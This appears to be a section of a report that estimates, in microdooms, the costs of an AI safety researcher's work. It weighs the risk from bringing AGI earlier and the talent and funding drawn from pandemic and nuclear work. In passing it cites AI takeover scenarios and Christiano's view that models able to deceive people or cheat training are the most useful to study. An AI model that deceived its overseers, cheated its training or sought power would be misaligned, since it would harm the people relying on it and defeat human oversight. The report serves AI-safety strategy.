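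For the state risks, McAleese uses Ord's estimates per century: 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks. These total about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes 10,000 microdooms of AI risk and adds about 30 of state risk. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up. By his own numbers, though, there is no reason to wait that long, because AI risk would be close to zero after 50 years and any further delay would only add to the total risk.

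Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 8%, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. McAleese considers the argument that this is a reason to hurry, because if superintelligence came first, it might help humanity survive the other dangers, whereas if it came last, humanity would have to survive all of them and then AI too. He replies that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy called differential technological development.

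Comparing 8% with 10% does not tell us whether to wait another year, because both are totals for a century. What matters is how much each risk changes during that year. Let r be the risk from AI and h the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe that a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented. Waiting a year then lowers total risk if

yearly fall in r > h × (1 − r)

The factor of (1 − r) is there because people who escape a pandemic may still die in an AI catastrophe. If we spread Ord's 8% evenly over the century and add the state risks, h is about 0.09% a year. With r at 25%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.07 points of AI risk. McAleese's one point is well above that, and so are the 0.34 points from safety research alone.

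The even spread could be wrong. If a cheap way to make a deadly virus were about to appear, h would soon jump. One commenter on Conjecture's post said they might prefer to take their chances with AGI if the world had more than an 11% chance of catastrophe without it, and mentioned war in Europe, nuclear proliferation and easier access to bioweapons. Whether waiting lowers the total risk in that case depends on the period they had in mind. Over 50 years, 11% comes to about 0.2 percentage points a year, and waiting still lowers the total risk at McAleese's rate. If the whole 11% fell within the next decade, waiting would add nearly as much risk as it removed.

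The weakest part of the model is the estimate of one point a year. McAleese guesses that three influences combine to produce a roughly straight line: the easiest problems get solved first, the field grows, and research becomes more relevant as AGI gets closer. He calls the estimate very uncertain but argues that it only has to be right within a factor of ten, since the risks he compares differ by much more than that. This argument works well for the state risks, which are about 300 times smaller. It only just works for the other new technologies, because a tenth of a point would barely clear the threshold of 0.07.

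### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) favours much less delay, largely because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that may kill them, but who will die of the disease without it. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for later work.

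Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching gives people longer lives on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The threshold is this high largely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

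The choice becomes harder if waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that until the launch, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year, and that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining AI risk each year. His assumptions imply a rule much like the one for existential risk. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

yearly fall in r > d × (1 − r) − 0.0007

where d is the yearly chance of dying from any cause, and the 0.0007 (1/1,400) allows for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. This rule reproduces the waiting times Bostrom publishes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, for example, the best time to launch is after eight months. If it starts at 50%, people should wait 9.4 years.

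With r at 25% and d at 2.5%, a year's delay has to remove 1.8 points of AI risk to be worthwhile for someone who counts ordinary deaths. For someone who wants only to minimise existential risk, it has to remove 0.07 points. McAleese's figure of one point a year lies between the two, so two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether AGI should come sooner.

The constant death rate also pushes the answer towards haste. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, not 2.5%. With 0.8% in the rule, a year's delay has to remove only about 0.5 points of risk to be worthwhile. If it removes one point, even people who care only about those now alive should wait, at least until today's population has aged and its death rate has risen.

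Bostrom shows that the best launch date also depends heavily on other value judgements, even when people agree about AI. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its value each year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best launch date is 29 years away. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again, and if each extra year of life is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries, the best wait is 4.4 years.

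### Why a late year may be worth more than an early one

Both models so far treat one year of preparation much like the next. Bostrom drops this assumption in a later version, where safety work speeds up once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system instead of its predecessors. In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 5% a year for the ten years before AGI. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows again. If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI becomes possible and then launch.

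If people in this scenario could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would do best to skip all ten years and then take the same 1.3-year pause. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on somebody being able to pause at the right moment, and he warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good. If competition ruled out any pause, people who had hurried to AGI would have given up ten years of safety work for nothing.

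Christiano makes a similar argument about the years before AGI when he warns that holding back makes later progress more abrupt. The argument concerns overhang, which is capability that existing hardware or methods would allow but nobody has yet developed. Holding back adds time now but takes some of it away later, when systems are more dangerous and time is more useful.

He gave an example with numbers. Suppose that someone's work makes AI a year more advanced today. The world loses a year of preparation at the present level of AI. But on his guess that AGI then comes only half a year sooner, the world gets back half a year near the end. If a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, then

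change in value = −1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

and the acceleration does no harm. If late years were worth three times as much, the acceleration would be a gain equal to half an early year. If they were worth only one and a half times as much, it would be a loss of a quarter of a year.

Christiano valued late years more highly. He thought that work done close to a catastrophe would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the safety community's work in 2023. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains that researchers will learn most from systems that can deceive people or cheat their training. He would also prefer the first transformative systems to cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion, because developers who are already spending heavily have less room for a sudden jump. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI a few days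 closer, and did not think this did much harm, partly because people were doing so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018.

Christiano's argument does not imply that faster progress is always harmless. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy (*Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group*) that faster progress might leave society less prepared but might also help with other existential risks. He was highly uncertain about the overall effect. By 2023 he thought that acceleration had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. He wrote that the world would probably have been in a better position if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and decide that the really useful safety work had not yet begun in 2023. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but put it at GPT-2.

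The example assumes that the half year is regained later, and the evidence for that is thin. Unpublished AI Impacts data show no sign that large advances slow later progress. Conjecture also objected that nobody can distinguish using up an overhang from discovering a new capability. Another participant in the discussion described an extreme case in which using up an overhang is the only step left before AGI. Taking that step would bring AGI immediately, and none of the time would be regained. This case becomes more plausible as AI gets closer to AGI, and the difference between early and late years shrinks.

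McAleese worries about a different kind of overhang. If chips keep getting cheaper while AGI is delayed, more organisations will be able to afford to build it, including some too small to employ a safety team. In the worst case, anyone could build it on a personal computer. He therefore thinks it would be better to slow progress in chips than in software. This is a reason not to delay AGI by keeping an algorithm secret, since chips would keep improving in the meantime.

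### Short timelines and leverage

If time near AGI is the most valuable, a person might conclude that their work matters most in the scenarios with the least time left. Forethought examines this by comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It considers how much a person could achieve in each scenario, which it calls leverage, but not how likely each scenario is.

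The usual argument for the earliest date is that fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger of an AI takeover will be greater. Forethought accepts both points, but also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. The value of preventing a takeover is

reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of the future without one

Forethought estimates that the future would be worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the future would be worth 55 to 90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence over a later transition.

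A person who could reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, whereas in a slower transition they might pay for large amounts of AI labour. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if the transition is more than ten years away. Forethought presents this as a rough note and does not have much confidence in the methods.

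A gain of 30 to 50% over the eight years from 2027 to 2035 is about 3 to 5% a year, more than McAleese's one point. But a researcher who delays AGI slightly would get only part of that gain, because the scenarios differ in more than their dates. Forethought expects a slower transition in 2035 partly because AI would have to be harder to improve for AGI to take that long, and her delay doesn't make AI any harder to improve. The estimates are therefore more useful for choosing which scenario to prepare for than for estimating the effect of changing the date.

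### Whether more people can replace lost time

Safety researchers sometimes argue that their work is justified, even though it also advances capabilities, because it advances safety more. Nate Soares rejects this argument in *A note about differential technological development*. He argues that some alignment research is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before.

He illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it completes all 900 person-years of parallel research.

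Soares thinks theoretical work on the nature of minds and goals is the most serial kind. His examples are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where one person spent years rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that sometimes a new generation has to grow up with the old ideas before anyone can see past them. Studying the behaviour of existing models is much more parallel, because many people can make observations at once. He expects only a few years between the first weak AGI and the point where it is too late, so a rush of new researchers at the end would not help with the serial work.

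Christiano disagreed. He summarised Soares's view as saying that alignment progress is serial while capabilities progress is parallel, and wrote that Soares had not really offered any evidence or argument for it. This is a little harsh, since Soares did give historical examples. But they come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and a commenter pointed out that such work is almost uniquely serial. Engineering speeds up a great deal when enough people work on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it.

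The other half of the claim, that capabilities research is parallel, also needs support. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. This applies to capabilities research as much as to safety research, and the four-minute estimate already includes a discount for it. Another commenter asked Soares whether building AGI has serial steps too. If it does, and safety researchers contribute only to the parallel part, they may hardly bring AGI closer.

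AI systems could also speed up serial research. A system that reads and reasons much faster than a person might do 25 years of thinking in a few months. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested worked fast, but on problems with a clear score, which Soares already regards as parallel research. How well his argument holds up depends on whether AI can speed up the invention of new concepts in the same way.

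Even if Soares is right, a tiny acceleration matters only if AGI and the solution would arrive at almost the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in the year after the solution, and that AGI without a solution always ends in catastrophe. Bringing AGI forward by a year then adds five percentage points of risk. If AGI without a solution ends in catastrophe only 20% of the time, the same acceleration adds one point, as in McAleese's model.

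### What accelerates AGI

The harm from an acceleration may also depend on its cause. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe, but it slows the company down and so lowers its chance of reaching AGI first.

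If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous when it arrives. Giving each company more resources also always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it raises the risk on arrival on one side of a critical number of companies and lowers it on the other. Below that number, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

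Something can bring AGI closer without making it more dangerous, so we can't judge the change in risk from the date alone. Suppose a company has 80 people working on speed and 20 on safety, and new funding lets it hire another 100. AGI comes sooner whether the company ends up with 150 on speed and 50 on safety or with 190 and 10, but AGI is probably safer in the first case and probably more dangerous in the second.

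If the invented researcher's method for detecting deception brings $10 million to a developer that already spends a lot on safety, part of the money may pay for more safety work. If the method helps a new company enter the race, the same acceleration of AGI could be worse than average. In the model, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can all improve the outcome in some circumstances. Some of these would slow AGI down, while others might not.

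Competition also affects whether anyone would use extra time well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which an AI catastrophe would hit every competitor, whoever caused it. A company faces the same possible catastrophe whether it deploys now or waits, because a rival may deploy in the meantime. Making the catastrophe larger therefore does not make anyone more cautious. If real developers behave like this, they would spend an extra year trying to move faster, and most of the benefit of delay would have to come from independent researchers and governments.

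The cancellation is exact only if a company cannot change the chance of catastrophe by waiting. In the Chicago model, companies can reduce that chance by spending more on safety, and a company that expects to win has some reason to do so.

### The cost of four minutes

With McAleese's one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, for each year of acceleration, the invented researcher's timing cost is

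0.0000075 × 10,000 = 0.075

or about 0.08 microdooms. Her direct effect was 16. The table shows how the cost changes with the value of a year. Each row assumes a total AI risk of 25% where it needs one, and keeps her four minutes fixed.

| What a year of acceleration does | Risk added | Cost of four minutes, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Late time regained makes up for early time lost, as in Christiano's example | 0 | 0 |
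| The world loses a year of safety research and nothing else | 0.34 points | 0.03 |
| McAleese's estimate | 1 point | 0.08 |
| Risk would have fallen by a tenth, Bostrom's "moderate" rate | 2.5 points | 0.19 |
| Ten times the loss of safety research, from Christiano's guess | 3.4 points | 0.26 |
| 5% chance that AGI narrowly beats the solution, with certain catastrophe | 5 points | 0.38 |

The sources support an increase in risk from an earlier AGI of anywhere from zero to about 0.4 microdooms, and they don't rule out a small decrease. Risk would decrease if late years were worth more than twice as much as early ones in Christiano's example, or if other dangers were growing faster than AI risk was falling. None of the positive values is a measurement. McAleese's is a guess that he expects to be right within a factor of ten, Bostrom chose his rates to show how the answer varies, and the 5%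 in the last row is invented.

A commenter on Soares's post guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. If that period would otherwise last four years, a fifth year adds about a third of a doubling, so it is worth 0.16 to 0.32% of the future. This is close to the value of safety research alone. Another commenter expected people to build superintelligence before they understood it, in which case the period would not exist.

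For someone who cares only about people now alive, 0.075 microdooms is an expected loss of 600 lives. The researcher brings AGI forward by about four minutes, in which about 470 people die. If AGI ended nearly all deaths on arrival and had a 75% chance of going well, her acceleration would save about 350 of them in expectation. So even on Bostrom's way of counting, the expected loss is less than twice the expected gain, and a somewhat lower value for the year of preparation would make the acceleration beneficial.

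The size of the shift in AGI timing matters more than any of this. The highest estimate of her contribution to capabilities implies that AGI arrives 6.6 hours earlier. This adds 7.5 microdooms if each year of acceleration raises risk by one percentage point, and 38 if it raises risk by five.

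## What does other risk-reduction work lose?

By McAleese's estimate, the invented researcher's four minutes add less than a tenth of a microdoom. Her absence from another field may do more harm. That field can lose the work she would have done, the money that pays her, and the attention that AI safety draws away from it. These losses need separate estimates because a person may be easier to replace than a grant, or the reverse.

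So far the example has assumed that she would otherwise have worked on pandemic prevention. Few people know so exactly what they would have done, so the calculation gives that a 20% chance, and an 80% chance that she would have done something with no effect on existential risk. Hazem, for instance, was choosing between safety research and starting a company, so choosing safety research would not have taken him away from another existential-risk field.

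### The job she turns down

The loss of her own work is

**talent lost = chance she would have worked on another risk × microdooms averted there × share left undone**

Suppose five years of pandemic prevention would avert 5 microdooms, and half of that work stays undone after others adjust to her absence. With all three inputs invented, the loss is 0.2 × 5 × 0.5, or 0.5 microdooms.

The figure of 5 microdooms would fit one more person joining a field of about 480 people working on engineered pandemics. This uses the earlier formula for AI and Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk from engineered pandemics this century, and assumes that each doubling of the field removes 5% of that risk. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, so on the same assumptions one more person in a field of 480 would avert only 0.15 microdooms. This may be too low, because a nuclear war could make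 other catastrophes more likely. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, suggests that it could push governments into relying on AI in dangerous ways, or break the taboo on large-scale biological warfare.

To estimate the share left undone, we have to follow the jobs. Say a laboratory offers her a post and she declines. The laboratory's second choice accepts and leaves a disease-surveillance agency, which replaces him with someone from a drug company. The drug company may go on to hire somebody too, but its work has no bearing on existential risk, so we can stop there. With invented figures, in microdooms:

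| Employer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 5 (her) | 4 (second choice) |
| Agency | 2 (second choice) | 1.5 (newcomer) |
| Total | 7 | 5.5 |

Pandemic prevention loses 1.5 microdooms, or 30% of what she would have contributed. If the agency can't replace the man it lost, the total falls to 4 and the loss rises to 3 microdooms, or 60%. If the laboratory finds nobody in the first place, the loss is the full 5. So the size of the loss depends mostly on whether the chain of replacements ends with a newcomer from outside the field or with a job that stays empty.

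*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) argues that somebody equally good won't always step in if you don't take a job. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and the first choice is often much better than the second. 80,000 Hours apologised for having encouraged the opposite assumption, which is common among people who hear about replaceability. In its early days, it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, which may have put people off good jobs. It considered the size of replaceability's effect highly uncertain and recommended asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

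Employers also differ in how they hire. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, describes firms that take every applicant above a certain standard. If the laboratory hires like that, it has no second choice waiting, and her refusal leaves it one person short. Kuhn argues that replaceability fails even at other firms, and illustrates this with an ordinary model of supply and demand. When one worker leaves such a market, wages rise slightly, which attracts some people and puts off some employers. If a 1% rise in wages brings in ε% more workers and makes employers cut the number they want by η%, then

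share left undone = η / (η + ε)

The share is one half if workers and employers respond equally strongly to changes in pay. It is close to zero if many people would switch fields for slightly better pay, and close to one if employers want to hire as many people as they can get at current salaries. The half in the example is therefore a neutral starting point. Salaries in pandemic prevention also depend on grants and government pay scales, which adjust slowly to a shortage of workers.

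Data from the wider economy suggest that employers refill most of the jobs people leave. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues, 2025) notes that American workplaces often report no net change in staff for years, although many people come and go. *Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan) reports that employers class 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who quit. That leaves 44 openings in new jobs for every 56 in old ones, so a new job leads to at most about 1.3 further vacancies on average. The true figure is lower because some people quit to retire or stop work for other reasons. These chains of vacancies are short, but the averages cover shops and offices with plenty of qualified applicants, while a laboratory that needs someone who can assess engineered viruses may have two or three candidates in the whole country.

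A second chain starts at the job she accepts. If she gets the job instead of another candidate, he might go into pandemic prevention and make up for some of her missing work, or join an AI company and add to the effect on AGI timing. People further along the chain are less likely to care about existential risk in particular, so any benefit to pandemic prevention probably shrinks with each step.

An employer that leaves a post empty also keeps the salary. If the laboratory saves $750,000 over five years and can avert 1 microdoom per million dollars, it recovers 0.75 microdooms. There is a 20% chance that she would have taken the post and, we assume, a 50% chance that it then stays empty, so the expected gain is 0.075 microdooms. The example treats this gain as already included in the half left undone.

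### The money that pays her

The counterpart for money is

**money lost = money spent on her × share that would have gone to other risks × microdooms averted per dollar there**

The researcher's salary is $150,000 a year, or $750,000 over five years. Suppose 20% of that money would otherwise have gone to work on other existential risks, where $1 million averts 1 microdoom. The loss is 0.75 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.15 microdooms. The 20% should include only money diverted from that work because she joins.

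The figure of 1 microdoom per million dollars seems low compared with the 5 microdooms for her own pandemic work, which would be 6.7 per million if that work also cost $750,000. Both figures can be right if good researchers are scarcer than money, so that extra grants mostly pay for weaker projects. If the diverted money could instead have hired someone as good as she is, the loss would be 1 microdoom, nearly seven times the loss at the lower rate.

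The two losses together come to 0.65 microdooms. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Talent | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic work was certain to be her alternative | 2.5 | 0.15 | 2.65 |
| Nobody does any of the work she leaves | 1 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Others do 70% of the work she leaves | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
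| Her alternative was nuclear risk, worth 0.15 microdooms | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| The diverted money could have hired someone as good | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| None of her salary comes from other risks | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Certain alternative, nobody replaces her, and the money could have hired someone as good | 5 | 1 | 6 |

She knows the first of these inputs better than anyone else. If she has an offer from a pandemic laboratory, she should use a number much closer to 100% than to 20%, which makes the estimated loss to other risk-reduction work about four times as high.

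### Whether AI safety takes money from other risks

How much money a safety researcher's salary takes from work on other risks depends on where AI safety funding comes from. If donors have a fixed amount to give, every dollar for AI safety comes out of something else. If interest in AI brings in new donors, other causes may lose nothing.

It is hard to tell from spending totals whether AI safety takes money from other risk-reduction work, because a budget that stays level might otherwise have grown. Suppose spending on AI safety rises from $100 million to $200 million while spending on pandemics stays at $50 million. If pandemic spending would have reached $60 million without the interest in AI safety, then that interest has reduced it by $10 million.

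*Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) collects grants from several funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Jacco at first thought that AI and other long-term risks were squeezing out global health, but withdrew some early observations after adding grants missing from the first version. When a reader asked whether AI had also taken money from work on pandemics and other catastrophic risks, Jacco made a quick breakdown and found that AI funding had risen, while funding for the other risks was about the same as over the previous five years. Jacco concluded that the extra AI money was either new or came from causes outside existential risk.

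Another reader found this hard to reconcile with cutbacks at several organisations. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter or a similar catastrophe, had cut back drastically. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also shrunk. Jacco replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. Both observations could be true if Open Philanthropy kept up its spending on pandemics while institutes that study many risks at once lost support elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's public database may also have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, which makes it less certain that spending on other risks stayed level.

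According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, with 86% going to AI and 7%, or around $2.4 million, to biosecurity. This split gives a rough idea of what the fund would do with a dollar it did not spend on AI safety, though one year's data doesn't show whether biosecurity used to get more. If the fund divided that dollar in the same proportions as its other non-AI grants, about half would go to biosecurity, well above the 20% in the example. But it might just as easily spend the dollar on another AI project, in which case other risks would lose nothing.

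### Why nuclear funding fell

Funding for nuclear risk reduction fell as AI safety was growing, so it looks as though interest in AI drew money away. In 2022 Toma, who had worked in peace and security philanthropy for more than 15 years, put private spending on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. Roughly $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which had announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after giving a final $30 million over three years.

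The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear funding was the largest single loss, and it did not happen because of AI, even though comparing the two funding trends might suggest that the money moved there. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* describes a 2020 evaluation which found that the grants had reduced nuclear risk but offered no "line-of-sight" to the foundation's own goals, which were a stronger international nuclear regime by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The Arms Control Association, which had received MacArthur's money for years and had good reason to look for a different explanation, reported the same one in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*.

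The departure still matters for estimating what a field loses when a person leaves. Toma expected a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. If a nuclear expert joins AI safety after her grant runs out, the nuclear field had already lost her, so her move adds no further loss. If she leaves while she still has funding, because AI safety pays better or seems to have a future, her move is a loss to the nuclear field, and it may last longer than five years if the field can't rebuild her expertise.

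Some of the replacement money came from people who also fund AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI and other extreme risks, told the field in 2022 that it expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. Toma calculated that this would leave a gap of only about $5 million a year once MacArthur's last grants ended. In 2025, Longview also helped launch a $10 million consortium meant to revive nuclear philanthropy, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. This is some evidence that concern about AI can benefit work on other risks, though Longview may attract donors who worry about several catastrophes and would have given to nuclear work anyway.

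The consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports that 12 won grants. A field that turns down 97% of its applicants is short of money more than of people with ideas, even though many of the rejected applications were probably weak. If the invented researcher had been one of those applicants, somebody else could have used her grant, so the share left undone would be well below one half. But diverting a dollar from the nuclear field would do more harm than diverting one from a field that struggles to hire.

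### Funds and advisers that turned to AI

Between 2017 and 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million to projects concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. Its managers closed it in 2026, and EA Funds, which housed it, launched the Transformative AI Fund with a new team. For now, the new fund will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them.

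Spending changed less than the new name suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that the old fund had already concentrated on AI for several years. Its grants averaged about $4 million a year. If less than half of that went to other risks, work on those risks has lost less than $2 million a year, and some of the applicants may find another funder. The managers were also leaving because they wanted to spend their time on other projects, they found the legal restrictions on unusual grants frustrating, and many other funders had begun to support AI safety since 2017.

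A second general fund, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, is closing. Since 2022 it has raised money from more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million to work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The two closures leave Giving What We Can, which helps people choose where to donate, without either of the funds it relied on for catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for evaluation in 2026. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (Giving What We Can, 2026) says that if the evaluation goes well, the nuclear fund will probably receive a share of the donations. The turn to AI may therefore send some small donors' money to nuclear policy instead, at least for a few months.

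Careers advice changes where people work more than where money goes. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) announced that the organisation would do little or no further research on careers outside AI, and conceded that those areas "will be more neglected". The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had continued to investigate others.

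80,000 Hours cut back on other risks where they competed with AGI for staff time. Writing an article about preventing nuclear war takes time from writing about AGI, so the organisation expected to publish very few such articles. Listing a job in nuclear policy takes hardly any time, so the job board still includes such jobs, though with a higher bar. 80,000 Hours kept its existing articles online and encouraged others to found a new advice service for biosecurity or nuclear careers. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. None of this shows how many people changed their plans, which we would need to know to estimate what other work lost.

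One researcher's responsibility for such a change is small even on pessimistic assumptions. If the new strategy diverts 50 people from other risks, each would have averted 5 microdooms, and half of their work remains undone, the total loss is 125 microdooms. Attributing all of that to the existence of the AI safety field and dividing it equally among 1,100 people gives the invented researcher a share of 0.11 microdooms. But 80,000 Hours made its decision because it thought AGI might arrive within a decade, and it would have thought so with one fewer safety researcher. The example therefore puts the loss from diverted attention at zero. A well-known researcher who persuades students to leave biology for AI would need a higher figure.

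### New money and overlapping work

Biosecurity can also gain from interest in AI, because people worry that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours still covers biosecurity where AI makes the danger worse, the Transformative AI Fund will pay for it, and Longview has funded groups that study how AI systems could accelerate biological misuse. This support is selective. A biologist who tests whether a chatbot gives useful advice on pathogens can now apply to funders who would not have looked at her work ten years ago. A biologist who designs hospital air filters can't apply to them, even though the filters would help against a pathogen regardless of how it was designed.

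AI may also increase the total money available. Some founders and employees of AI companies, who have become very rich, plan to give much of their money away. EA Funds quotes Nan Ransohoff's estimate that this could add $37 to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to philanthropy. Just 0.1% of the lower figure would be $37 million, close to the total that private donors spent on nuclear issues when Toma counted. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to go towards managing the arrival of advanced AI, so work on other risks may not benefit until later.

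There are already some signs of growth:

- Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, raised its 2026 support for the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. It called this a one-off surge and explained that it expected donors to have much more to give in the coming years.
- *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) counts about 12 organisations that each moved more than $10 million to effective charities, up from about 10 in 2024. Coefficient Giving became the first to move about $1 billion.
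- The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security, with AI as a main concern.

The increase for GiveWell's charities is the most informative of these. If AI were taking money from everything else, we would likely see it in global health, but the largest funder there is spending several times as much as it had planned. Still, global health is not existential risk, and a one-year surge does not show what will happen afterwards. Hewlett's money is new to AI safety, but the foundation could have spent it on something else, possibly another security risk.

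EA Funds argues that if the expected money arrives, the field will lack organisations and founders, not cash. The hypothetical researcher's salary would then take almost nothing from pandemic prevention, because its funders could afford to replace the money. But if pandemic laboratories have money for more posts than they can fill, nobody would do the work she leaves. The loss of money would fall from 0.15 microdooms to zero and the loss of talent would rise from 0.5 to 1, so the total loss would rise from 0.65 to 1.

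### Crowding out within AI safety

A newcomer can also displace other safety work. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, someone asked Christiano to suppose that, a century later, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. He gave five possibilities in rough order of plausibility. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done better alignment work, or more of it, and the last was that he had brought dangerous AI closer.

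He suggested several ways this could happen. Newcomers might feel that they had to engage with his writings before anyone would take them seriously, and find that annoying. His influence might make the field look like a confused mess with low standards, or make people think somebody had the problem under control. He might also claim an idea early and leave too little credit for someone who would have developed it further. None of these people would have applied for his job, so a correction for additionality would not account for them.

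Christiano guessed that about half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight. But for people making a serious effort to do good, he considered the possibility that their work doesn't matter far more important than the possibility that it does harm. He also doubted that one person could change the world very much by accident. His position was unusual because he was one of the best-known researchers in a much smaller field. The invented researcher is unlikely to put anyone off by being too prominent, but she will use a supervisor's time, a desk and a share of the computing budget.

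Small effects of this sort could matter more than the loss to pandemic prevention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for every ten researchers like her who join, the field loses one person whose work would have been three times as valuable as hers. Her share of the loss is 0.1 × 3 × 16, or 4.8 microdooms, more than seven times the 0.65 from pandemic work and money. This loss reduces AI safety work, so it belongs in the direct effect, not the diversion cost. The report's example does not subtract it and leaves the direct effect at 16.

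Michael Dickens, a critic of current research, complains that experiments on today's models crowd out work on far more capable ones. His complaint is about priorities as much as numbers. If a supervisor can take on only one student, a project on current models that will produce a paper within six months has an advantage over a slower project on a system that nobody has built yet.

Christiano argued against this in 2021. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humanity would fail because people did a poor job under pressure at the end, rather than because alignment was extremely hard. In that case, it would be most useful to have teams with practice at aligning the best existing models. Even if alignment did need big new ideas, he expected these teams to test and apply them. On this view, a field that neglected work on current models might have good theories that nobody knew how to apply.

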